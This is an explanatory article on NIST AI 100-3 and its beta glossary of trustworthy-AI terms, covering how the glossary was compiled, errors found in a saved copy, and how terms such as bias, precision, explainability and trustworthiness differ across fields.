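# NIST AI 100-3: "The Language of Trustworthy AI" and its glossary of terms

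## What NIST AI 100-3 is and whether it is finished

NIST AI 100-3 is a short document about a glossary of terms for trustworthy artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards, published it in March 2023 under the title *The Language of Trustworthy AI: An In-Depth Glossary of Terms*. Despite its title, the document contains no definitions. Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) describe it as "a guide and record of the development" of the glossary. The definitions are in a separate spreadsheet, which NIST released the same week as a beta, a working version open to comment.

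NIST has finished the guide but, as far as its public pages show, not the glossary. In the summer of 2026, more than three years after the release, NIST still called the glossary spreadsheet a beta. The two are easy to confuse because NIST uses one title for both.

### The framework behind the glossary

NIST developed the glossary alongside a larger project, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to produce such a framework, and NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, two months before the guide. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. It sorts their work on risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The govern function applies to all of an organization's work on AI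 risk, while the other three apply to particular systems at particular stages.

The framework also contains a list of what makes an AI system trustworthy. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that holds the list, has seven entries:

- **Valid and reliable:** the system meets the requirements of its intended use and keeps performing as required, for a given time and under given conditions.
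- **Safe:** under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient:** it resists unauthorized access and use, and it withstands unexpected events or degrades gracefully.
- **Accountable and transparent:** people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, which is a precondition for holding anyone to account.
- **Explainable and interpretable:** people can learn how the system works and what its output means in context.
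- **Privacy-enhanced:** its design helps to safeguard human autonomy, identity and dignity.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed:** its makers and users address harmful bias and discrimination.

NIST treats the first of these as the base for the others and warns that they can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy may reduce accuracy when data are sparse. The framework can help an organization notice such a trade-off, but the organization has to resolve it.

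Several terms in this list have similar meanings in ordinary speech. NIST distinguishes three of them as follows: transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how it reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the result means to the user. For reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety, NIST uses definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 international technical specification on the vocabulary of trustworthiness. The framework gives one definition of each of these terms, chosen for its purpose, while the glossary can list several definitions of the same term. The AI RMF itself is therefore the place to check what NIST means by "reliability" in that framework.

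### Guidance, consensus standards and law

The AI RMF and the glossary are voluntary guidance. An agency writes such guidance, often after asking for comments, and organizations adopt as much of it as they like. It lacks the legal force of a law and the formal agreement behind a consensus standard. A law is binding because a legislature or regulator has the power to make it, and courts or agencies can penalize those who break it. Experts draft, comment on and approve a consensus standard under the formal procedure of a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) or the engineers' association IEEE. Following the standard is usually a choice, although a contract or regulation can require it.

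The AI RMF is guidance that many people helped to shape, not a consensus standard, although NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the process behind it as "consensus-driven". NIST consulted widely, through a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, but it decided the final text and published it as its own. OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of AI policies, classes the framework as non-binding and voluntary. NIST also meant the framework to be "law- and regulation-agnostic", that is, usable under whatever legal rules an organization already has to obey.

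AI 100-3 is a report about a reference tool, and its number also points to this modest standing. NIST files everything numbered AI 100 under "Reports". It has a separate AI 300 group for recommendations and specifications, and it issues standards for the federal government in another series, the Federal Information Processing Standards.

A definition gains no legal force or new status as a standard when NIST copies it into the glossary. It keeps whatever authority it had in its source, which may be a dictionary or a standard that went through ISO's procedure.

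### The publication record

Daniel Atherton and Patrick Hall of BNH.AI, a US law firm that specialized in AI, wrote the guide with Reva Schwartz and Peter C. Fontana of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which also leads the work on the AI RMF. They thank Gregory Falco and his students at Johns Hopkins University for early help in finding terms and definitions. NIST's Editorial Review Board approved the guide on 29 March 2023. Its DOI is 10.6028/NIST.AI.100-3.

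The main text is four pages long and has three sections, on the glossary's aims, development and visualization. The visualization section contains only the word "Forthcoming."

On 30 March, the day after the approval, NIST launched the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center (AIRC), the website that hosts the spreadsheet (American National Standards Institute [ANSI], 2023). The announcement came during that week's White House Summit for Democracy. According to NIST's *About the Center*, the first release gave access to the AI RMF, its companion playbook of suggested actions, and the glossary.

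NIST said in its launch bulletin that the glossary was a beta because work was continuing on ways to show how the terms relate to one another. A final glossary would follow "at a later date based on input from the community". So the guide's third section is empty and the spreadsheet is labeled a beta for the same reason, the lack of a visual map of the vocabulary. Atherton and colleagues could publish their account of the method without the map, but NIST evidently did not want to call the glossary final until it had one.

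On 31 July 2026, NIST's *Glossary* was still a Google Sheet "in beta format" on the AIRC page. NIST said a final release would come later but gave no date.

Since then NIST has changed its wording about the glossary more visibly than the glossary itself. NIST also keeps a much larger *Glossary* of cybersecurity and privacy terms, and a notice in the late-May 2026 version directed readers who wanted AI terms to the AIRC. An executive order of 29 September 2026 then told federal agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence". According to NIST's page on the topic, the order gives the new term the meaning that US law already gives to "artificial intelligence". By November NIST had rewritten its notice to match, and the notice now refers readers to "this other glossary" for the rest of the field's terminology, presumably the same spreadsheet. NIST announced no final release in either notice.

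NIST is also revising the AI RMF, according to the online edition of its *Executive Summary* (2023). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. It is unclear whether the glossary will adopt the framework's new wording.

### What NIST set out to do

Atherton and colleagues name four uses for the glossary. It should help people who are trying to put trustworthy AI into practice understand one another and encourage people from different disciplines to work together. Newcomers can start with it. Organizations can use it with the AI RMF or by itself, in any sector and for any kind of AI system.

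"The Language of Trustworthy AI" is meant to make readers aware of the several meanings that common terms already have in a field that draws on computing, statistics, psychology, social science and law. Atherton and colleagues write that the goal is "not to declare one specific meaning for identified terms". A lawyer and a statistician who disagree about "bias" could look the word up in the glossary, discover that they have been using it differently, and then say which sense they intend, without either having to change their usage.

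In the summary in NIST's online catalogue, Atherton and colleagues leave out the disclaimer and write that the continuing aim is "to provide a common language to improve discussions related to AI". Someone who read only the catalogue could reasonably expect a standard vocabulary with one approved meaning per word. The stated aim is compatible with the disclaimer if a common language means a shared list that everyone can consult, but not if it means that everyone uses the words in the same way. The glossary fits only the first reading because it allows several definitions of a term.

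Schwartz described a similarly modest purpose in FedTech's *NIST's Newest Research Center Helping Agencies Understand AI Risks* (2023). Schwartz told the magazine that most thinking about AI concerns performance, while trustworthy AI has a good deal of its own language. The team "wanted to make sure that people could be familiar with those terms", a much less ambitious goal than getting people to agree on them.

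The guide also contains six design principles. Three concern content: alignment with existing standards, coverage of emerging technologies, and definitions from many disciplines. A fourth is consultation with subject experts. The remaining two commit NIST to regular review with feedback from the AI community, and to promoting the glossary among researchers, developers and policymakers. Atherton and colleagues say NIST will keep adding terms and updating definitions as technologies change. This plan is a little inconsistent with the promise of a final glossary, because even a "final" release would later be revised if NIST follows it.

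### What a citation can rely on

NIST's (2020) procedure for its technical publications lets the agency's library replace a file to fix small errors during the first ten calendar days after publication. Any later correction requires an errata update or a new revision, each with its own DOI. NIST calls the version with the active DOI the "official version of record". The wording of the guide, AI 100-3, has therefore been fixed since about the second week of April 2023, so a quotation from it will still match years later.

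When NIST withdraws a publication, it normally adds a cover page that gives the reason and names any successor. A document without one counts as the most recent version. The guide has no such cover page, and in August 2026 NIST's citation record still listed it under its original date and DOI. No revision or withdrawal has come to light since.

NIST has not revised or renumbered AI 100-3, but it has revised a companion report, AI 100-2, on the terminology of attacks against machine learning. NIST published AI 100-2 in January 2024 and later issued a revised edition under a new number, AI 100-2e2025. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of a further edition, numbered SP 2400-102e2026, and invited comments until 18 December.

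These protections do not cover the spreadsheet. It is a web resource outside the technical series, and NIST can add a term, reword a note or drop a definition without issuing a new edition or a new DOI. For the AI RMF, NIST set up version numbers and a table that records every change. The guide contains no comparable scheme for the glossary, so even the glossary's size is unclear. Atherton and colleagues count 511 terms with at least one definition, while FedTech reported more than 800 six months later. The list may have grown, or the magazine may have counted terms that still lacked a definition. The guide does not show which, because it records the glossary as it stood in March 2023.

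Official bodies have had the same difficulty. In a report on AI accountability, NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, cites *The Language of Trustworthy AI* and dates it 22 March 2023, a week before the review board approved the guide. The date may refer to an earlier version of the spreadsheet. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology credits most definitions in its AI glossary to the same title, also dated March 2023. The DOI for that title leads to four pages of text that contain none of the definitions.

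For a statement about aims or method, citing the guide and its DOI is enough. A citation for a definition should name the glossary, the term, the work from which NIST took the wording, and the date of access. It should preferably also point to a saved copy, since the live spreadsheet may change. NIST gives similar advice to users of its cybersecurity glossary: "Cite the source publication, not this website." It also does not want people to treat that glossary's definitions as "official" or "preferred".

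## How the glossary was compiled and what an entry contains

The glossary began in early 2022 as a database. Atherton and colleagues designed it so that every definition has a short citation tag, which leads to a full reference on a second sheet. By early May they had defined about 150 terms. They then gathered preliminary feedback from more people and widened the project, and by the autumn the list had grown to about 500 terms "requiring definition". That figure counts every term on the list, whether or not its entry was finished.

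The feedback also shaped the layout. Each term has room for up to five definitions, with further columns for legal definitions, synonyms, related terms and clarifying notes.

By the guide's count, 218 of the 511 defined terms had at least two definitions, and the other 293 (57%) had only one. Only a minority of entries can therefore show the "multiple meanings" that the project set out to display. The counts imply a total of between 729 definitions, if each of the 218 terms had two, and 1,383, if each had the maximum of five. The bibliography has only 379 citations because one source often supplies definitions for many terms.

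### A saved copy of the spreadsheet

The Oregon Legislature's 2024 committee papers contain a copy of the glossary, which shows what the entries look like and includes the bibliography. The copy cites an article dated 21 March 2023, so it was made between then and the committee's work in 2024. NIST's review board approved the guide eight days after the article's date.

This copy of the glossary may not match NIST's own version exactly. At least one column seems to be missing, because several definitions end with "See note" but the copy has no notes. Someone may also have added to it. The most likely addition is "copilot", which has no source and two descriptions of AI software assistants, one of which reads more like a trademark filing than a definition. The missing source does not prove that the entry was added, since a few others, such as "membership inference", lack one too.

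The copy shows that the guide's count of definitions is a poor measure of the number of meanings. "Discrimination" has one definition, about treating people worse because of the category they belong to, although statisticians also use the word for a model's ability to tell classes apart. "Sensitivity analysis" has three definitions, but two are identical. "Ethics" has six numbered senses from Merriam-Webster in a single cell. The citation count is also slightly inexact. The copy's bibliography lists two works on "splinternets", the splitting of the internet into separate networks, but the glossary has no such term. The compilers presumably dropped the term and forgot to remove its references.

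### Where the definitions came from

The team first chose terms widely used by people who work on trustworthy AI, including words with meanings in more than one field. Atherton and colleagues add that some terms had "problematic valences" and needed a suitable synonym. "Strawperson", the copy's name for the straw man fallacy, is probably one such synonym.

For each term, the team then searched for existing definitions in roughly this order:

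1. **Existing glossaries from well-known sources,** including ISO standards and government reports. The OECD's glossary of statistical terms is one that the compilers used often.
2. **Scholarly papers, online technical books and software documentation.** The definition of "alignment" comes from a philosophy paper, and that of "favorable label" from the glossary of AI Fairness 360, a toolkit for measuring bias.
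3. **Other web pages and printed textbooks,** if the earlier steps had found nothing or the team wanted to add to what they had found. "Kill switch" has a definition from the website Techopedia.

The order favors wording that other experts have already reviewed, but it didn't exclude other wording, because the team could go on to the third step even after succeeding at the first. Atherton and colleagues also drew on preprints, journalism and dictionaries. When they found no written definition of a term, they sometimes borrowed one from a similar term. In the Oregon copy, for example, the entry for "data analytics" includes a psychology dictionary's definition of "data analysis". In a bibliography note, a compiler concedes that the two terms "are not necessarily synonymous".

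Starting with existing glossaries seems to have influenced the choice of terms as well as the definitions. More than fifty entries in the copy take a definition from one IEEE guide to intelligent process automation, which is software for running business procedures. This is presumably why the glossary includes business-process terms such as "customer", "parent process" and "start event".

The bibliography is correspondingly mixed. Its formal sources include ISO/IEC 22989 (the international standard on AI terminology), a joint ISO, IEC and IEEE vocabulary of software engineering, ISO/IEC TS 5723, and many NIST publications. Less formal sources include Merriam-Webster (for "engineer" and "executive"), a student's honors project (for "ex-nomination"), a zine about TikTok (for "content harms"), and Wikipedia (for one definition of "graph" in the mathematical sense). The compiler who chose Wikipedia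 wrote in a note, "I realize Wikipedia is not the best source". The bibliography also includes ChatGPT's web address.

An informal source matters less for "executive" than for a new technical term. "Generative artificial intelligence" has two definitions, one from the consulting firm McKinsey and one from the technology news site MarkTechPost. Both date from the first three months of 2023, when interest in the subject was growing quickly and formal vocabularies probably didn't define the term yet. Newcomers were likely to look it up, which was a reason to include it before a standards body had defined it. Readers can at least see from the citation tags that neither definition comes from a standard.

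More than thirty entries take definitions from ISO or IEC standards, or from Google's machine learning glossary, as quoted in "Notes on Measurement", an unpublished manuscript by a NIST team. The tags usually name the original source too, so readers can check the wording there, but they can't check it against the manuscript.

### One row, column by column

The entry for "accuracy" fills all five definition columns. After each definition comes a narrow column with its tag:

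1. **OECD:** how close computations or estimates come to the true values that the statistics were meant to measure.
2. **FDA_Glossary:** "A qualitative assessment of correctness or freedom from error."
3. **FDA_Glossary:** an instrument's capability to approach a true value, which depends on its precision and its bias.
4. **Raynor:** the percentage of correct predictions that a machine learning system makes on a particular set of data, typically data kept out of its training.
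5. **ISO/IEC_TS_5723:** how close results come to the true values, or to values that people accept as true.

Only the Raynor definition specifies a quantity that a machine learning engineer can calculate. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test cases correctly, its accuracy is 90% and its error rate is 10%. The definition that NIST uses in the AI RMF is in the last column, so the order of the columns is not a ranking.

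The next two columns are "Related terms and synonyms" and "Legal definition applicable". Both are empty for "accuracy", even though "precision" and "error" have their own entries and could have been listed as related terms. The related-terms column still includes an instruction to the editors to spell each related term exactly as it appears in the first column. Consistent spelling would let software connect the entries automatically, so the instruction may be preparation for the visual map that NIST has yet to release.

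To find a source, the reader looks up its tag in the first column of the bibliography sheet. The row has cells for title, author, publication, volume, issue, pages, year, web address and notes. "OECD" refers to the organization's 2007 *Glossary of Statistical Terms*, and "FDA_Glossary" to a 1995 glossary of software terms from the US Food and Drug Administration. "Raynor" is William Raynor's 1999 *International Dictionary of Artificial Intelligence*, but the title cell in its row contains the title of the FDA glossary, apparently pasted there by mistake.

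Atherton and colleagues chose this structure so that "a simple scripting algorithm" could turn the tags into references in any citation style. This works only if the tags match exactly and the cells are correct. In the Oregon copy, a script would print the wrong title for Raynor. It would also fail on most entries that rely on the unpublished NIST manuscript, because their tag, "aime_measurement_2022", is misspelled in the bibliography as "aime_measruement_2022".

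The glossary puts legal definitions in the same columns as other definitions, despite the plan for a separate legal column. For example, the entry for "biometric data" gives definitions from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and a NIST introduction to information security, in that order.

The GDPR and the CCPA define biometric data differently. Under the GDPR, biometric data are personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. Its examples are facial images and fingerprint data. The CCPA covers characteristics that someone uses, or intends to use, to establish a person's identity, alone or together with other data. Its list of examples is much longer and includes DNA, typing rhythms, gait,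 and sleep or exercise data that contain identifying information. The CCPA therefore explicitly lists the kind of data a sleep tracker collects. Whether the GDPR's definition covers them depends on whether processing the data makes it possible to identify the wearer.

Seeing the two texts side by side is useful for a company that operates in both places. But the entry does not explain which law applies to whom, and it shows the wording from when a compiler copied it, so anyone with a legal question has to consult the current statute.

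### How reliable the entries are

Atherton and colleagues write that "All definitions were checked for technical accuracy." They do not say who checked them, how, or whether anyone rechecked them after later edits. The Oregon copy contains mistakes, so the check did not catch everything, at least in that version.

The clearest mistake is in the entry for "type II error", which is a test's failure to detect something that is there. The entry's first definition is correct, but its second is "true positive rate", the share of real cases that the test does detect. If 100 patients have a disease and a test finds 80 of them, the true positive rate is 80% and the type II error rate is 20%. A reader who relied on the second definition would report the error rate as 80%. The two rates always add up to 100%, so the compilers may have left out a "one minus" when they copied from the statistics textbook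 they cite. The copy's entry for "false negative" states the relationship correctly and lists type II error as a related term.

The entry for "processor" has a similar problem. The GDPR defines a processor as a person or organization that handles personal data on behalf of someone else. The Californian text beside it in the copy defines "processing", an activity, and the same sentence appears again under "processing", where it belongs.

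The definitions of "descriptive analytics" and "diagnostic analytics" both refer to the question "Why did something happen?" That question suits diagnostic analytics, but descriptive analytics normally concerns what happened. Both definitions are attributed to the IEEE guide to process automation, so the mistake could be IEEE's or the compilers'.

Other faults seem to come from reorganizing the spreadsheet. Under "eavesdropping", the first two definitions are identical and describe an attacker who listens passively. The other three describe an active attack, in which the attacker gets between two parties and can alter their messages. Their tags point to the page for "man-in-the-middle attack" in NIST's cybersecurity glossary, and a note in the bibliography calls them definitions of "man-in-the-middle", but the copy has no entry under that name. Evidently an editor merged two entries and kept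 only one heading.

The entry for "human values" is stranger. It has a mathematical definition, the quantity that a function "takes upon application to a given quantity", between two passages on ethics and technology. The bibliography also suggests an explanation here, since its note gives the term as "values". The mathematical definition would have been reasonable under that heading, but it stopped making sense when someone narrowed the heading to "human values".

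Cases like these could have occurred even if someone had honestly checked every definition, because each text is accurate for the term it originally defined but ended up under the wrong heading. To catch that, someone would have had to reread whole entries after the last round of editing. "Type II error" is different because its second definition would be wrong under any heading.

The copy also contains unfinished entries. The most conspicuous is "fairness", one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in the AI RMF. Its only definition is a fragment from a book on the meanings of English words, followed by an editor's reminder: "We have to get the full definition from the book". The heading includes a question about whether "algorithmic fairness" needs its own entry. A compiler took the first definition of "adverse impact ratio", a measure of discrimination in hiring, from a consultancy's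 website because the original US government source was hard to find. The compiler noted that the citation "should not stand as the final citation".

A few terms in the copy have no definition, including "representativeness" and "decision subject", the usual name for a person about whom a system makes a decision, such as a loan or job applicant. The guide's count of 511 excludes these terms because it covers only those with at least one definition.

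A visible gap like this is unlikely to mislead anyone. The entry for "type II error" is more likely to mislead because it looks complete, with two tagged definitions. NIST invites corrections by email and may have fixed any of these entries in the live spreadsheet since the Oregon copy was saved.

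## Why one term has several definitions

Atherton and colleagues cite polysemy, the linguists' term for one word having several meanings, as a reason for adding definitions to an entry. They argue that people who know a word's other meanings can see beyond their own "silo" and work more easily with colleagues from other fields. This argument holds only if fields use the same words differently, people misunderstand one another when they are unaware of the differences, and listing the meanings helps.

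Different fields use the same words differently. In machine learning, "active learning" means that an algorithm chooses which examples to learn from. To a teacher, it means that students discuss things in class instead of only listening. "Integrity" can mean that nobody has altered a file without permission or that a person is honest. A "policy" can be a government's general principles or the rule by which a learning program picks its actions. The glossary includes both meanings of each of these terms. But a term with several definitions does not always have several meanings. The entry for "expert system" uses all five definition columns to describe much the same thing, a program that uses experts' knowledge to solve hard problems. More than half of the terms have only one definition.

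It is less clear how often such differences cause trouble. Context usually shows which meaning is intended. In a lesson plan, for example, "active learning" would mean a teaching method, not an algorithm. Confusion is more likely when two meanings fit the same sentence. A lawyer and a statistician may both approve a hiring tool after hearing that it "shows no bias", without noticing that they understand "bias" differently.

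Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, call words like this "counterfeit" boundary objects. Star and Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" in 1989 for a concept that several communities share although each adapts it to its own work. Communities that share a genuine boundary object know that their readings differ, while those that share a counterfeit one each believe that the others read the word as they do. On this account, a list of meanings could help just by exposing the difference, even if the lawyer and the statistician still wanted different things from the tool.

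That is a reason to expect the glossary to help, but Atherton and colleagues report no test of whether readers understood one another better with it, and nobody else appears to have published one. A small experiment would be enough. Pairs of people from different fields would try to agree on requirements for an AI system, half of the pairs would have the glossary, and researchers would count how often partners meant different things. The glossary may not help much, because it helps only those who look a word up, and people who feel sure they know what "bias" means have little reason to.

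### When a contract needs one meaning

The main objection to listing several definitions of a term is that it shows readers a disagreement without settling it. An auditor needs one definition to decide whether a system passes, and a contract that promises a system "free of bias" needs a definite meaning if the parties end up in court. Standards bodies and legislators agree on one meaning through a formal procedure, whereas NIST left the choice to the reader.

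When a term has several definitions, users can pick one and cite it. A bank could write into a contract that "bias" has the meaning given in ISO/IEC 22989. This is less work than drafting a definition, and anyone who dislikes the choice can see which definition the bank used.

Citing a definition often leaves important details unspecified. In the glossary, the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of bias is a systematic difference in how certain objects, people or groups are treated. A bank using this definition would still have to specify which groups to compare, which outcomes count as treatment and how large a difference it will accept. A vendor could also pick whichever definition its product satisfies and truthfully report that the product is unbiased. Apart from an occasional label, the glossary offers no guidance on which definition suits which purpose. Citing a definition therefore works well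 when people only need to know what others mean, but much less well when they want different things.

### Bias

Some of the five definitions of "bias" concern error. The OECD describes an effect that systematically distorts a statistical result, unlike random errors, which balance out on average. A statistics textbook defines bias mathematically as the expected value of an estimate minus the true value, or E(θ̂) − θ. Other definitions concern unequal treatment. Mark Coeckelbergh's book on AI ethics defines bias as discrimination for or against particular individuals or groups, which is close to the ISO/IEC wording. AI Fairness 360 combines both ideas, starting with systematic error and then singling out the kind that favors privileged groups.

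A hiring tool may count as biased under one definition but not another. Suppose the tool predicts how well applicants would do a job and selects everyone who scores above a cutoff. It selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, so the ratio of the selection rates is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment regulation, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a substantially different rate of selection. Yet the tool's prediction errors may average zero in both groups, in which case a statistician could correctly call its predictions unbiased.

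A tool can also satisfy the four-fifths rule and still be biased in the statistical sense. Suppose it selects 40 of 100 applicants from each group, so that the ratio of selection rates is 1, but scores everyone in group B ten points too low. With correct scores, 55 people in group B would have passed the cutoff, so the tool wrongly rejected 15 of them.

After the lawyer and the statistician clarify their terms, they may still disagree about what the employer should do. Suppose the predictions in the first example were perfect, and 50 applicants from group A and 30 from group B would do the job well. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the employer would have to select ten people from group B who would not do well, or turn away 13 from group A who would. No definition can remove that conflict. The glossary's entry for "fairness metric" includes a warning from Google that many fairness metrics "are mutually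 exclusive".

Much also depends on how we determine who would do well. If the tool learned from supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors underrated group B, its errors would average zero only when measured against those low ratings. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against job discrimination, makes a similar point about the law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows writes that under the Civil Rights Act, the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

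The glossary's separate entry for the four-fifths rule compares selection rates with that of the group with the highest rate. Two definitions under "adverse impact ratio" instead divide the disadvantaged group's rate by the advantaged group's. If group A's rate is 0.50 and group B's is 0.30, the methods agree when group A is the advantaged one. When group B is, the second method gives 0.50 / 0.30, or about 1.67, and a check for ratios below 0.8 would miss the gap. A contract that uses "adverse impact ratio" therefore has to specify which group's rate is the denominator.

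The four-fifths rule was never a legal test of discrimination, and the EEOC states in the passage the compilers copied that it "is not intended as a legal definition". The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Justice Department called those guidelines unlawful and unconstitutional in an opinion of 9 June 2026, and OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, then removed references to them from its regulations.

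The EEOC also plans to rescind them. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and let other agencies interpret the guidelines themselves. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, but no final rule seems to have followed by early December. Burrows argues that the Civil Rights Act still protects workers from AI screening that creates unfair barriers. A ratio of 0.6 could therefore still matter in a lawsuit, even if fewer agencies use 0.8 as the threshold.

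### Precision

For a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, precision is the share of its positive results that are correct. If a fraud detector flags 100 transactions and 80 of them are fraudulent, its precision is 0.8. In measurement science, precision is how closely repeated measurements agree. A scale that shows 52.0, 52.1 and 52.0 kilograms for a 50-kilogram weight is precise, even though each reading is about 2 kilograms too high. The glossary's entry includes a definition from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which says that precision of this kind "does not relate to the true value".

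Both measures can apply to the same fraud detector. If it always gives the same answer for the same transaction, its results are perfectly repeatable, even if every flag is a false alarm, which makes its precision as a classifier zero. A detector with some randomness might flag 100 transactions on Monday and a largely different 100 from the same list on Tuesday, with 80 correct each time. An engineer would report a precision of 0.8 on both days, but a measurement scientist would call the results imprecise because the flagged transactions changed so much.

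Mixing up the two meanings also makes other entries hard to follow. One definition of "accuracy" treats it as a function of an instrument's precision and bias, which makes sense if precision means repeatability and bias means systematic error. A reader who instead used the fraud detector's 0.8 as the precision and the hiring tool's selection ratio as the bias would get a meaningless result.

The entry for "precision" alternates between the two meanings across four columns. It lacks the labels that the compilers gave to most of the definitions of "bias", so readers have to sort the meanings themselves. Listing several definitions works best for words like this, because once the meanings are sorted, there is little left to argue about and the engineer and the measurement scientist can report both figures.

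### Explainability and interpretability

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying" a system's operation, or how it made a decision, and interpretability as what the output means given the system's purpose, or why it made that decision. The glossary does not make this distinction clear.

Suppose a model rejects a loan application. An explanation of how it reached that decision might list the inputs and their weights and show that the applicant's debts pushed the score below the cutoff. An engineer could use this to check the model. The applicant is more likely to need an explanation of why, for example that people with such large debts miss payments more often than the lender will accept. A buyer whose contract requires only an "explainable" system might get the list of weights and nothing that an applicant could use.

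The glossary's definitions do not follow NIST's distinction between explainability and interpretability. Coeckelbergh's definition of explainability concerns the ability to tell others why you made a decision, although NIST assigns "why" to interpretability. Google defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present a model's reasoning in terms that people understand, which is close to what NIST calls explainability. The National Security Commission on AI, a former federal advisory body, combined the two in its definition of explainability, which calls for reasons that are meaningful to users and reflect how the system produced its output. The glossary lists each word in the other's "Related terms and synonyms" column, and that heading leaves open whether they mean the same thing.

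NIST had distinguished interpretability from explainability before work on the glossary began. In a report based on experimental psychology, NIST (2021) argued that they are distinct requirements, and that interpreting an output means relating it to the system's purpose and to users' goals, values and preferences. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk that October, NIST (2021) tied explainability to whether people can easily understand how a model operates, and interpretability to whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision.

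The Oregon copy's entries for the two words include neither version. They also omit the AI RMF's version, although the compilers quoted the framework elsewhere. A newcomer who read both entries would learn, correctly, that people use the words loosely, but not that NIST has a more exact usage. The compilers could easily have added that usage without declaring it the only correct one.

Other organizations group these ideas differently. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) compares NIST's framework with guidelines from the OECD and the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The EU group treats explainability as part of transparency, and the OECD puts the two in a single principle. An American supplier and a European customer could easily write "transparency" into the same document and mean different things by it.

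### Trustworthiness and trustworthy AI

The definitions of "trustworthiness" and "trustworthy AI" differ so much in scope that one product can meet some and fail others. For example, a call center might use software to judge its employees' emotions from their voices. The software runs on well-protected servers and deletes each recording after scoring it. An outside tester has confirmed that it agrees with human raters on 90% of recordings, as the supplier promised. But employees cannot find out how it arrived at their scores.

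| Source of the definition | What it requires | The call-center software |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-37, a guide to managing security risk | Protection of information and of people's privacy against threats | Passes |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Meeting stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way | Passes for the employer, but perhaps not for employees |
| AI RMF | Seven characteristics, from valid and reliable to fair | Mixed: secure, but weak on transparency and explainability |
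| EU expert group | Lawful, ethical and robust | Fails in the EU |

The software fails the EU group's test because the EU's AI Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. In a country without such a ban, the same software could count as lawful, though it might still fail the ethics requirement. NIST's list has no legal requirement and no pass mark, so an organization would have to decide how much the lack of transparency matters.

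The result under the ISO/IEC definition depends on whose expectations count. The employer expected the scores to agree with human raters, and they did. Employees are also stakeholders, and they may expect the scores to reflect how they actually feel, which agreement with raters does not show. The AI Act states that there are "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition.

Kennedy-Mayo and Gord find that the EU group, the OECD and NIST largely agree on the characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. Groups that agree on these characteristics can still judge the same product differently. A security engineer who called the call-center software trustworthy would be right under the definition in SP 800-37 but could still badly mislead the employees' representatives.

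Lasser-Chere and colleagues make a more basic objection, that words borrowed from psychology, such as "trustworthy", mislead the people who govern AI. They argue that a trustworthy person can be relied on in unfamiliar situations because that person has a stable character, but an AI system's good record under familiar conditions does not justify the same confidence. In their view, the AI RMF's emphasis on "Trustworthy AI" steers organizations toward certifying a system once instead of checking its outputs continuously. They would replace "trustworthiness" with "performance-based reliability", meaning consistent output within known operating conditions.

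They also object to NIST's account of interpretability. They argue that asking why a system made a decision encourages auditors to rely on the system's own explanation, which comes from the same statistical process as the decision and is not independent evidence. The warning is a good one, but NIST's definition doesn't require the answer to come from the system. An auditor could change one input at a time and observe what happens. The security commission's definition of interpretability in the glossary includes being able to predict the effect of such a change.

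The paper is a conceptual analysis, and its evidence that vocabulary causes bad governance is thin. It opens with Microsoft's response to the erratic behavior of its Bing chatbot in 2023. Microsoft wrote that long conversations could make the model "confused" and limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues think this wording made other remedies harder to notice, such as software that detects unusual outputs. But they concede that they cannot show different words would have led to different engineering, and that the limits were defensible anyway.

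The definition in ISO/IEC TS 5723 answers much of the objection to "trustworthy". It applies to data and products as well as organizations, makes no reference to character, and requires that someone be able to check whether the expectations are met. The AI RMF requires reliability under given conditions, which is close to the replacement that Lasser-Chere and colleagues propose.

People who don't read a definition may still misunderstand the term, though. A manager who sees "trustworthy AI" in a brochure may well think of a dependable colleague. "Verifiable" also doesn't specify how often to check, so an organization that uses the ISO/IEC definition would do well to list the expectations, the conditions under which it tested them and the date of the next test. Lasser-Chere and colleagues do not expect the older words to disappear, and they accept that laws and contracts have given some of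 them fixed meanings. They advise organizations to use the new vocabulary internally and record which legal term each new term corresponds to.

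## How the glossary relates to standards and who has used it

People who want to use different vocabularies together can collect the meanings already in use, agree on one meaning for each term, or map one vocabulary to another. Collecting is quick because everyone can keep their own meanings, but readers still have to choose among them. If people agree on one meaning, readers don't have to choose, but agreement takes longer and some people have to give up their usual wording. A map records which terms correspond, so each group can keep its own, but someone has to update it whenever either vocabulary changes.

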